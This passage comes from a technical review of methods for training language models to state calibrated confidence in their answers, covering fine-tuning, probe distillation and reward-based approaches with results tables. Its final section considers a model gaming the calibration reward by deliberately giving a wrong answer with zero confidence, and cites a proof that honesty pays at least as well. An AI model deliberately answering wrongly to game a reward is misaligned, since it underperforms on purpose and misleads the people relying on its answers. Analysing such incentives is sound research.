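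Huang and colleagues drew 2,000 questions from each of nine reasoning datasets. Their training loss is the sum of two terms. One penalizes the gap between the probability of "Yes" and the label, and the other trains the model to write the answers with high labels. The table shows results on test questions from three of the nine datasets.

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
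|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.137 | 0.038 | 0.724 | 0.754 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 0.280 | 0.102 | 0.742 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.812 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.874 | 0.169 | 0.686 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SVAMP | 0.896 | 0.245 | 0.751 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.576 | 0.056 | 0.661 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.467 | 0.400 | 0.643 | 0.556 |
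| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, SVAMP | 0.304 | 0.120 | 0.493 | 0.713 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, ARC-Easy | 0.202 | 0.114 | 0.629 | 0.669 |

ECE fell in all nine cases, but the largest improvements started from an unusually bad baseline. Qwen was right on 89% of GSM8K questions, so an ECE of 0.874 is possible only if it gave "Yes" a very low probability even after correct answers. An isotonic curve fitted to a few graded answers would have corrected much of that error without fine-tuning.

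AUROC is a better test because it depends only on the order of the scores, which isotonic regression cannot reverse. Self-Calibration raised average AUROC over the three datasets from 0.70 to 0.82 for Qwen and from 0.59 to 0.65 for the DeepSeek model, but left it at 0.76 for Llama. The method is intended for deciding when to stop sampling, which a later section covers.

### Uncertainty Distillation

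Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, have the model state its confidence in one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". Unlike Self-Calibration, their method needs an answer key:

1. The model answers each of 20,000 questions 100 times, and they calculate the share of samples that give each distinct answer.
2. Isotonic regression on the graded answers converts each share into a probability of being right.
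3. They sort these probabilities into five ranges of equal width, one for each phrase.
4. They append the phrase to the answer and fine-tune the model on the reasoning, the answer and the phrase together.

Suppose answers given in 70% of samples are right 65% of the time, and answers given in 20% of samples are right 10% of the time. In the remainder example, 9 then gets "high confidence" and 3 gets "very low confidence". This is a response-level estimate because two answers to the same question can get different phrases. Agreement overstates accuracy on average, and using the answer key corrects this, but the wrong answer to question C still gets the same phrase as every other unanimous answer.

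Before training, the phrases were a poor guide to accuracy. When Hager and colleagues asked Llama-3B for its confidence on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, 68.4% of the answers in its lowest confidence category were right, compared with 65.1% in its highest. The table compares AUROCs after sorting every method's scores into five categories.

| Model and dataset | Asked without training | Token probabilities | 20 samples grouped by meaning | Predictor on hidden states | Uncertainty Distillation |
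|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.627 | 0.667 | 0.555 | 0.693 |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.644 | 0.646 | 0.669 | 0.743 |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.632 |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.531 | 0.601 | 0.595 | 0.784 |

The fine-tuned models did best in all four cases, even against a method that draws 20 samples at inference time. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because the sampling method was not trained on these datasets and because sorting continuous scores into five categories loses some of their ordering. ECE does not apply, since the phrases don't correspond to specific probabilities.

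The isotonic step was important for Llama-3B on SocialIQA, where AUROC was only 0.680 without it. Isotonic regression can't put the labels in a better order, so it probably helps by changing how they fall into the five categories. If most answers have a share above 0.8, the raw shares give nearly all of them the same phrase. Converting the shares to probabilities first spreads the answers over more phrases, which gives the model more to learn from.

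### A preregistered failure

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the recipe on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Before evaluating the model, Cacioli publicly preregistered the method and the rules for judging the result. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

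Gemma answered 2,000 training questions ten times each. Each question's label depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli fine-tuned the model on its most common answer to each question, paired with the label. The plan also included a filter to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, so the model wouldn't learn wrong answers.

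The filter removed almost all the low-confidence examples. Of the 2,000 questions, the model got 963 right every time, 729 wrong every time, and 308 right some of the time. A question with no correct samples can't have a correct most common answer, so the filter dropped all 729 of the always-wrong questions. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963, or 87%, had the label 95%. A model can fit such data well by writing "95" after every answer.

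Gemma did roughly this. It gave close to the maximum confidence to 98.4% of its answers, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Under the preregistered rules, this result meant stopping.

Cacioli then ran an exploratory experiment on all 2,000 questions, with no filter. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 in a control run with the same labels shuffled between questions. The model fitted the real and shuffled labels equally well in training, so it can memorize either kind, but only training on the real labels generalized to new questions. This second experiment wasn't preregistered and used one model and one random seed. The changes in AUROC that Cacioli reports, −0.052 and +0.168, don't match the differences between the reported AUROCs, which are −0.045 and +0.220.

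The successful model almost always wrote "5%" or "95%". This fits the argument about written numbers, since 85% of the labels were at one end of the scale or the other.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

The model can separate likely successes from likely failures, but it is overconfident in both directions. These figures give a Brier score of about 0.21. Replacing the two numbers with 22% and 77% would lower it to about 0.17, while always predicting the average accuracy would score 0.25. A model that states only two values can't distinguish a marginal accuracy of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

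Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, and concludes that one pass recovers about 77.5% of the sampled signal. But this "self-consistency" is the number of correct samples, which can only be counted with the answer key. When a model gets most questions either always right or always wrong, that count almost determines whether it will be right again. Nobody could get the 0.999 in use, where there is no answer key and sampling shows only how often the answers agree. The 77.5% is also measured from an AUROC of zero. Measured from chance, which is 0.5, one pass recovers 55% of the signal.

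A linear probe on the original model is a more useful comparison. It reached 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle layer. The probe was tested on a different set of answers, since fine-tuning changed them, but the result suggests that the hidden states held more information than the fine-tuned model's stated estimates. Hager and colleagues found that stated estimates did better than a probe, so neither approach is reliably better.

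### Copying a probe into words

If a probe is more accurate, one could use its scores as the labels. Xi and colleagues did this with the probe described in the previous section. They call the method probe-guided self-distillation:

1. A reasoning model answers each training question 20 times and states its confidence each time.
2. The probe scores every trace.
3. They overwrite the confidence in the trace with the probe's score, including any number that appears within the reasoning.
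4. Starting with the trace whose score is closest to the question's average, a second language model checks whether the wording still fits the new number, and they keep the first trace that passes. This excludes a trace that calls an answer "definitely true" and then gives it 35%.
5. They fine-tune on 10,000 of the remaining traces, starting from the base version of the model, which has not yet had its training in reasoning.

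For example, Qwen3-14B answered that the first British European City of Culture was York, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe scored the trace at 0.665, so the training example keeps York and the hesitant reasoning but changes the confidence from 85 to 66.

The probe is needed only during training. In one variant, each trace's label is the average probe score of the question's 20 traces, so the label estimates marginal accuracy. The table compares these labels with others for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA.

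| Label | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
| No training, isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 |
| Share of samples correct | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.119 |
| Agreement rate | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.116 |
| Probe score of the trace | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.092 |
| Average probe score of the question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.090 |

Isotonic regression alone reduces the ECE to 0.013, so on familiar data the benefit of fine-tuning is better ordering, which also lowers the Brier score.

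The poor result for the share of correct samples is puzzling, because that share is a direct measurement of marginal accuracy. In a second experiment on MMLU, it predicted the accuracy of new samples on the training questions with a root-mean-square error of 0.066, compared with 0.255 for the probe. Yet the model trained on that share had an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on probe scores.

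Xi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the model can learn. The probe's score depends only on the hidden state, which the fine-tuned model can also compute. The measured share also reflects differences between questions that the hidden state doesn't capture. The model can memorize those differences for the training questions, but this doesn't help on new ones.

Writing labels as text probably contributes. The probe's scores already average over questions with similar hidden states, so the language model only has to copy them. Measured shares are more extreme, and the language model would have to do the averaging itself, which token-by-token training doesn't encourage.

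One test by Xi and colleagues supports both explanations. They kept the ranking from the measured shares but replaced the values with the probe's less extreme ones. This cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.096 to 0.047. On other datasets, the new values made no difference, and the probe's ranking accounted for most of its advantage.

A model fine-tuned to match a probe also learns the probe's errors. On MMLU questions where Qwen chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the fine-tuned model was similarly confident.

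### The habit of writing high numbers

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B without any of this training. Each model mostly gave a few high confidence values, even after wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Wang and colleagues designed their fine-tuning method, CalibSFT, to correct this before reinforcement learning on confidence, which a later section covers, but they also tested it alone.

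Its label is a compromise between marginal accuracy and the outcome of the individual response. If q is the share of 50 samples that were correct and z is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the label is

0.5 × q + 0.5 × z

In the remainder example, q is 0.7, so correct responses have the label 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. The average label is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7, the same as the marginal accuracy.

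The label encourages the model to look for mistakes in a trace, but it doesn't train the model to state the probability that the trace is right. Traces that use Fermat's little theorem are right 90% of the time, but their average label over many samples is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8. Traces that multiply by hand are right 40% of the time, but their average label is 0.55. Stating these averages gives a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.15 for stating each method's actual accuracy and 0.21 for always stating 0.7.

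The compromise did better than either part alone. Wang and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.177 with it, compared with 0.199 for shares and 0.325 for single outcomes. AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.733 for shares. Xi and colleagues lost nothing by giving every answer to a question the same label. The difference may be because a short factual answer offers less to check than a mathematical trace, which can contain a visible mistake.

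About 61% of the labels in the full dataset are exactly 0 or 1, because on many questions the model is always right or always wrong. To stop these labels from dominating, CalibSFT uses the same number of training examples for each of 100 label values. This weakens the link between the labels and real success rates. Suppose 90 responses to questions that look alike have the label 1 and 10 have the label 0.5, for an average of 0.95. If balancing leaves 10 of each, the average falls to 0.75.

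Overall, CalibSFT clearly improved Qwen3-8B's estimates on the eight mathematics benchmarks, lowering ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 and the Brier score from 0.332 to 0.173. Always predicting the model's accuracy on each benchmark would give a Brier score of about 0.203. But on GSM8K, where the model was right about 94% of the time before and after training, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. The model now greatly understated its accuracy on easy problems, which is the kind of error balancing would produce. When Wang and colleagues left out balancing, the average ECE was slightly worse, at 0.164, but the Brier score and AUROC were slightly better. Balancing did greatly widen the range of numbers the model used. This was its purpose, since reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces.

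Producing the labels takes most of the computing time in these methods. Wang and colleagues used about 147 GPU-hours to sample 50 responses to each of nearly 37,000 questions, and about 9 GPU-hours for fine-tuning. Hager and colleagues report 350 GPU-hours of sampling for SocialIQA and three hours on two GPUs to fine-tune a model. Fewer samples may be enough. With ten samples per question and a much smaller training set, CalibSFT's Brier score was 0.177 instead of 0.173, and sampling took about 32 GPU-hours.

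### When confidence training makes the model check its work

Fine-tuning on confidence can also change how a model reasons. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on GSM8K problems. The label was the share of ten samples that were correct. Like Cacioli, they call this label self-consistency, although it requires the answer key. They applied the loss only to the tokens that state the confidence, so the training gave the models no examples of reasoning to imitate.

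For Llama-3.2-3B, ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.813. The model also began to check its own work, with phrases such as "let me double-check". GPT-4.1 judged that 20% of the Llama model's responses contained self-checking, up from less than 1.5% before training. Responses with low confidence were longer and contained more checks. Part of that pattern would appear anyway, because low confidence is more common on hard problems, which take more steps.

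When Jang and colleagues trained the model on random confidence labels, its responses were about 49 tokens shorter than with the real labels, which removes most of the 62-token increase. So learning to predict success, rather than fine-tuning in general, seems to have caused the longer answers. The mechanism is unclear, but the model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its confidence, so a change that makes signs of difficulty easier to detect at the end of a response could also affect the text before it.

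This makes the estimate more expensive than the few tokens it takes to write.

| Model | Tokens per response, before | After | Increase | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 227 | 289 | 27% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 250 | 292 | 17% | 67.9% | 69.6% |

A 27% increase in response length is still tiny compared with drawing 20 samples, and the extra tokens may have improved accuracy enough to justify them. But a probe adds almost nothing to the length of an answer. If a reasoning model's responses grew by 27% from 10,000 tokens, each estimate would add 2,700 tokens. Jang and colleagues tested only models that write a few hundred tokens, so the percentage may not carry over to longer responses. Comparisons of how much compute these methods use should measure the whole response, not only the confidence statement.

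### What happens to the answers

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers better or worse, whereas a probe doesn't change them. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models above, and which answers or reasoning the researchers trained them to write along with the confidence.

| Experiment | Other text in the loss | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Answers with high labels | 77.4% | 80.4% |
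| Hager and colleagues, Llama-3B, MMLU | Right answers, and at most one wrong answer per question | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Cacioli, Gemma 3 4B, with filter | Most common answer, if right | 57.2% | 49.6% |
| Cacioli, Gemma 3 4B, without filter | Most common answer | 57.2% | 49.7% |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | The model's own sampled traces | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| Jang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | None | 68.7% | 71.3% |
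| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, confidence only | None | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, full CalibSFT | Correct responses | 59.3% | 58.5% |

Training on the confidence tokens alone does not reliably preserve accuracy. It raised accuracy for Jang and colleagues and lowered it by almost 16 percentage points for Wang and colleagues, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. As an optional safeguard, Jang and colleagues tested a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities when writing the reasoning and answer. They didn't need it when the model stated its confidence last. When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, accuracy fell below the original level even with the penalty, and fell sharply without it.

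CalibSFT instead trains the model on its own correct reasoning, and on the confidence after both right and wrong responses. It averages the reasoning loss and the confidence loss separately, so that thousands of reasoning tokens don't outweigh a few confidence tokens. Leaving out the wrong reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 58.51% without it and 58.46% with it. Having some loss on the reasoning at all seems to protect accuracy.

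Self-Calibration protects answers similarly but without a key, by training on answers with a high weighted agreement rate. In the nine comparisons above, accuracy rose in seven and fell by at most 0.7 percentage points in the other two. The protection may depend on how much weight the answers get. When Huang and colleagues replaced their confidence loss, Smooth L1, with squared error, Llama's accuracy on an object-counting test dropped from 65.9% to 56.5%. With its usual settings, Smooth L1 is half the squared error for any two probabilities. If they used those settings, the switch only doubled the weight of confidence relative to answers.

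Hager and colleagues found a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. Their training set can contain one right and one wrong answer to a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, so the model sees wrong answers far more often than it would write them. When they increased the number of wrong answers per question from none to three for a smaller model, Instruct-T5, AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757 and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7%. A second model, which had already trained on the same tasks, showed almost no such effect.

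However, wrong answers in the training data can't explain Cacioli's result. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 percentage points with or without the filter, which removed the low-confidence examples but didn't prevent the drop. Some other part of the training must have caused it, perhaps three passes over a small set of short answers.

Xi and colleagues have the clearest evidence that changing only the confidence numbers does not reduce accuracy. They chose traces by probe score, which can change which answers the model learns, but overwriting the numbers in those traces does not change the answers. When they trained on the same kind of traces without overwriting the numbers, accuracy was 74.7%, nearly the same as the 74.9% with new numbers. The gain over the original reasoning model came from starting with the base version. When they started from the reasoning model instead, accuracy stayed at 72.9%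 and ECE was still only 0.031.

Any change in accuracy also makes the labels out of date, because they measure how often the original model succeeded. If the original model had a marginal accuracy of 0.7 on a question and fine-tuning lowers it to 0.6, a model that has learned its label perfectly will still output 70%. Sampling the fine-tuned model again would update the labels, but retraining on them could shift the answers again. A correction that takes less compute is to grade one new answer per question on a few hundred questions and fit an isotonic curve that maps the fine-tuned model's stated confidence to its accuracy.

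## Can one generation give a whole distribution over answers?

A confidence of 0.5 in one answer does not show how the other half of the probability is distributed. The model may give the same alternative answer in all its other runs, or it may give ten different ones. In the first case, a person checking the result has only two candidates to compare.

The whole distribution also gives a better estimate of marginal accuracy. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of runs that end in each answer. Without an answer key, nobody knows which of these shares is the marginal accuracy. But if the shares are calibrated, the expected marginal accuracy is

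p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If the top answer has a share of 0.5, the sum of the squared shares is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when there is one other answer, and 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275 when there are ten others at 0.05 each.

### Building a training text from ten samples

Zhao and colleagues train a model to write several worked solutions in one response, with a probability for each. Suppose a question asks for the probability that two dice add up to 7 or 11, which is 8/36, or 2/9. In ten invented runs the final answers are 2/9, 1/6, 8/36, 7/36, 2/9, 1/18, 1/6, 2/9, 7/36 and 1/4. Their method, Dist2ill, turns these runs into one training example:

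1. Merge equivalent answers. 8/36 equals 2/9, so 2/9 has four runs.
2. Calculate each answer's share of the ten runs.
3. Keep the three most frequent answers and add up the remaining shares in a slot called "others".
4. For each answer kept, pick one of the traces that reached it at random.
5. Join these traces into one text, most frequent answer first, with a special delimiter token after each slot.

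| Slot | Content | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trace that reaches 2/9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A trace that counts only the sevens and reaches 1/6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | A trace that counts 5 and 6 as one roll and reaches 7/36 | 0.2 |
| 4 | The word "others" | 0.2 |

None of this uses an answer key, so the targets are agreement rates. They have the weakness already described, which is that a wrong answer repeated in every run gets a target of 1.

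"Single pass" here means one longer generation that contains several solutions. The saving comes from not generating each of them separately at full length.

### The two loss terms

The model learns to write the text, and a small added network (the head) learns the probabilities from the hidden states at the delimiters. Its outputs p̂ for the four slots sum to 1. With π for the target probabilities, the loss is

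L = L_text + λ × L_prob

L_text = −log P(training text | question)

L_prob = −(π₁ log p̂₁ + π₂ log p̂₂ + π₃ log p̂₃ + π₄ log p̂₄)

If the head outputs 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for the dice example, L_prob is 1.38. The minimum is 1.33, which L_prob reaches when the head outputs the targets exactly. The weight λ starts at zero and then rises, so that the model learns the format before the probabilities.

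The head outputs numbers, so it avoids the problem with training on written percentages. Zhao and colleagues note that the model could write the probabilities in its text instead, which would turn the method into stated confidence.

### Results on MATH-500 and AIME

They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off, and tested them on MATH-500 and on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The table gives the ECE of the top answer and pass@3, which is the share of questions with at least one right answer among three. For the single-answer method, pass@3 counts only one answer.

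| Model and method | ECE, MATH-500 | ECE, AIME | Pass@3, MATH-500 | Pass@3, AIME | Tokens, MATH-500 | Tokens, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, single answer | 0.164 | 0.833 | 83.6% | 16.7% | 754 | 2,320 |
| 4B, prompted for three answers | 0.399 | 0.875 | 57.2% | 8.3% | 452 | 1,351 |
| 4B, Dist2ill | 0.090 | 0.402 | 79.8% | 18.3% | 1,013 | 1,917 |
| 4B, three separate samples | 0.096 | 0.435 | 84.4% | 23.3% | 2,057 | 7,694 |
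| 4B, 100 separate samples | 0.032 | 0.195 | 89.6% | 46.7% | – | – |
| 8B, single answer | 0.154 | 0.768 | 84.6% | 23.3% | 825 | 2,582 |
| 8B, prompted for three answers | 0.202 | 0.740 | 78.2% | 18.3% | 799 | 1,484 |
| 8B, Dist2ill | 0.081 | 0.281 | 82.8% | 20.0% | 1,058 | 1,693 |
| 8B, three separate samples | 0.095 | 0.341 | 85.4% | 26.7% | 2,669 | 8,049 |
| 8B, 100 separate samples | 0.043 | 0.119 | 90.0% | 48.3% | – | – |

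The single answer is a very weak baseline for calibration because Zhao and colleagues treat it as fully certain, which makes its ECE of 0.164 on MATH-500 equal to its error rate. Three separate samples are a fairer comparison. Dist2ill has a slightly lower ECE than three samples and needs about half the tokens on MATH-500, but 100 samples are much better calibrated. On AIME, Dist2ill is still badly miscalibrated.

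Dist2ill also lowers accuracy. The trained 4B model solves 79.8% of MATH-500 questions with three tries, while the original model solves 83.6% with one. Zhao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the trained model's top answer, but it must therefore be at least 3.8 percentage points lower than the original's. For the 8B model, the gap is at least 1.8 points. On AIME, the three-try and single-answer scores differ by one or two problems.

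Shorter reasoning could well explain the lost accuracy. Dist2ill writes several solutions, yet on MATH-500 it uses only 34% more tokens than a single answer with the 4B model and 28% more with the 8B model, and on AIME it uses fewer. If the 4B model writes three solutions on MATH-500, each has about 340 tokens, less than half the usual length. A GPT model had shortened the sampled traces before training. Training a model on single shortened traces would test this explanation, but Zhao and colleagues don't report such a run.

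Dist2ill's log-loss figures are hard to interpret. The paper's formula defines the loss as −log of the probability given to the correct answer, with a tiny constant added inside the logarithm. The single-answer results imply that the loss is about 18.4 when the correct answer is missing. Dist2ill's 4B model leaves out the correct answer on 20.2% of MATH-500 questions, so its average loss should be at least 3.7, but the reported figure is 2.47. The calculation may have given credit for probability in the "others" slot, which the other methods don't have.

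### How many samples did the training use?

The argument for these targets depends on many samples, because agreement rates from a few traces are poorly calibrated. But Zhao and colleagues report sampling "K=3" traces per training question. Elsewhere K is the number of answers kept, so this description may be imprecise.

If the targets did come from only three runs, they have two flaws. Three runs can't produce more than three answers, so the "others" slot always has a target of zero. The top answer's share is also too high on average, because an answer is more likely to rank first when it is overrepresented by chance. In the remainder example, the correct answer, 9, has a true share of 0.7. When 9 takes the first slot after three runs, with ties settled at random, its average target is 0.80.

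The results are consistent with this explanation, since the trained models are about as well calibrated as estimates from three fresh samples. The models also repeat answers, even though the prompt requires three distinct ones. The 4B model averages only 1.5 distinct answers per MATH-500 question. Training on three traces that often agree would encourage this repetition. Training on 100 traces per question might improve calibration considerably.

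### Averaging over weights

Zhao and colleagues also have a version for multiple-choice questions, without reasoning traces. Its teacher is a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over some of its weights instead of one fixed value for each. They draw 100 sets of weights, average the resulting probabilities for the answer options, and train an ordinary model to reproduce the average. In this version, "single pass" means reading the question and its options once.

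With Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, ECE was 0.098 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.029 for the teacher and 0.026 for the student. Accuracy was about 88% for all three. The student had a lower ECE than the teacher on five of six datasets, which is possible because it learned from 100 draws, while the teacher used ten in the test.

This average is taken over weights, so it reflects uncertainty about which weights the training data support. It may be a good measure of confidence in an answer, but it is not marginal accuracy, which is the success rate of a single model with fixed weights.

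### Asking for a distribution without training

The prompted rows in the table come from Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method in which the model gives several responses and a probability for each. One version, reproduced in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), includes an instruction to sample the responses at random from the full distribution. With this prompt, the 4B model's pass@3 on MATH-500 was 57.2%, compared with 83.6% for a single ordinary answer, and its whole response was shorter than one ordinary solution. On a geometry problem, it gave the same wrong radius, 7/2, three times without any working. It assigned two of those responses probabilities of 0.65 and 0.75, which add up to more than 1. The 8B model lost much less accuracy, so the prompt may work better with stronger models.

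Other attempts at prompting have had mixed or poor results. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) compared prompting strategies, some of which ask for several guesses, and found that none was consistently best. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) describes a medical image model fine-tuned to output only an answer. When a prompt also asked for its confidence, none of its 726 responses contained a readable value. Without the fine-tuning, the model gave a confidence in 8 of 20 responses, but every value was 0.0.

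Listing alternative answers can still help to correct an overconfident model. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* attributes much overconfidence to suggestibility, meaning that a model tends to accept a claim put to it, especially when it knows little about the subject. The method corrects for this by normalizing confidence using wrong alternatives that the model generates itself. If a model gives 0.8 to each of three incompatible answers when it judges them separately, dividing by the total reduces each to 0.33.

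### Do the listed answers match what the model would sample?

ECE compares probabilities with correctness, so it can't show whether a list matches the answers the model gives across repeated runs. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly. A second model predicts missing words in a fresh answer, once after reading a summary of the possible answers and once after reading 50 samples. The score is the distance between the two sets of predictions, so lower is better.

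The table compares three outputs on 3,000 factual questions: the model's single most likely answer, a summary it writes after reasoning about the possibilities, and a summary it writes after reading ten of its own samples.

| Model | Most likely answer only | Summary after reasoning | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 96 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 97 |
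| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode on | 103 | 104 | 90 |

For the larger models, listing possibilities without sampling was worse than giving one answer. The models can describe a distribution when they see samples from it, but without the samples they list plausible alternatives that they would rarely give. Qwen2.5-72B listed several answers in its summary in about two thirds of cases where its samples all had the same answer, and in 85% of cases where they differed.

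Training didn't solve the problem. When Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 summaries of real samples, the score improved on the training questions but not on new ones. Similarly, Xi and colleagues' model could memorize measured success rates but couldn't predict them for new questions.

Dist2ill's success on new questions doesn't contradict this finding, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can be calibrated on average while giving the wrong distribution for individual questions. The tasks also differ, since a model can work out an alternative solution to a mathematics problem in writing, but its alternative answers to a factual question may depend on associations it can't inspect. Comparing Dist2ill's probabilities for each question with how often each answer appears in 100 new runs would show whether it has learned the distribution.

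Another approach is to change the samples to fit the stated distribution, as *Sample What You Say* (2026) does with tasks such as flipping a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005. Doing this with answers to real questions would change the model's marginal accuracy as well as its estimate.

### Rewarding a list of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, use reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write three different answers, each with a stated confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If the model answers the remainder question with 9, 3 and 1 at confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reward is

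1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1²)/3 = 0.91

This reward requires an answer key and trains each confidence toward the probability that the answer is correct. Dist2ill's targets are instead the shares of runs that give each answer. On question C, a model trained with this reward could learn to assign low confidence to its most frequent answer.

The table compares this training with training that uses a similar reward for one answer and one confidence. ECE and Brier scores are for the top answer. The constant column gives the approximate Brier score for always predicting the method's average accuracy. Token counts are for three answers, which the single-answer model has to generate separately.

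| Dataset and training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Constant | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, one answer | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1,378 |
| Medical diagnosis, three answers | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 510 |
| Questions with missing context, one answer | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1,782 |
| Questions with missing context, three answers | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 622 |
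| Programming, one answer | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 518 |
| Programming, three answers | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 251 |

Training on lists saves many tokens and finds more correct answers per set of three on all three datasets. On medical diagnosis, it averages 0.77 correct answers per set, compared with 0.65 from three separate samples and 0.49 from prompting the single-answer model for a list. The confidence estimates are disappointing, though. Their Brier score is barely better than a constant prediction's on medical diagnosis, despite a very low ECE of 0.01, and worse on the other two datasets.

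Puri and colleagues attribute the poor calibration on questions with missing context to the model's tendency to give three confidences that add up to 1. The right answer is among the three on only 27% of these questions, so the total should usually be far lower. The reward allows any total up to 1, but the model didn't explore low totals enough during training to learn to use them. An explicit "others" slot like Dist2ill's might help, since the numbers could then add up to 1 while leaving some probability for unlisted answers.

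In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) have a model state a probability distribution over the candidate answers. They found that this encourages more thorough reasoning about confidence, because the model has to consider the alternatives before assigning a probability to any one answer.

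## Does reinforcement learning on single outcomes teach the same quantity?

The reward for listing three answers builds on a simpler reward for one answer. The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer, and c is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give each response the reward

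c − (q − c)²

The method's name, RLCR, stands for "Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards". At a stated confidence of 0.9, the reward is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. "Single pass" here means one ordinary response that includes a stated confidence.

### Which probability does the reward teach?

Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, given everything the model has written before q. As with a probe trained under squared loss, the expected penalty, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², is smallest at q = p, and training needs only one outcome per response.

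This reward also avoids the difficulty that supervised training has with written numbers, because the squared penalty depends on the values of the numbers and the log loss on tokens does not. Suppose the model is right in 60% of a group of responses that it cannot distinguish. Writing "1" 60% of the time and "0" otherwise gives an average penalty of 0.48, while always writing "0.6" gives 0.24.

The quantity that q estimates depends on what the model has written before stating it. In RLCR, the model writes the trace and the answer first, so q is response-level confidence. On the remainder question, a model that can tell which method it used should state 0.9 after a theorem trace and 0.4 after multiplying by hand. If the model has to state q before it reasons, it can base q only on the question, and the best q is the marginal accuracy, 0.7.

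This requires that no part of a solution comes before q. A model that starts solving the problem while estimating its accuracy, as gpt-oss-20b may do, already has a partial solution, and its best q depends on how that attempt went. Stating q also must not change the reasoning that follows. If a model abandons attempts sooner after writing "0.3", the reward trains q toward the accuracy of runs that start with "0.3", which may be lower than that of ordinary runs.

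Damani and colleagues checked how much RLCR's confidence depends on the reasoning trace. They sampled 16 confidence statements for one fixed trace and answer, and 16 more from fresh traces on the same question. Confidence varied noticeably more across the fresh traces than for the fixed one, as it should if it is specific to each response.

### Would a deliberate error pay?

A model can avoid the confidence penalty entirely by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. This earns a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that an honest attempt never does worse. If the model states q = p, its expected reward is

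p − p(1 − p) = p²

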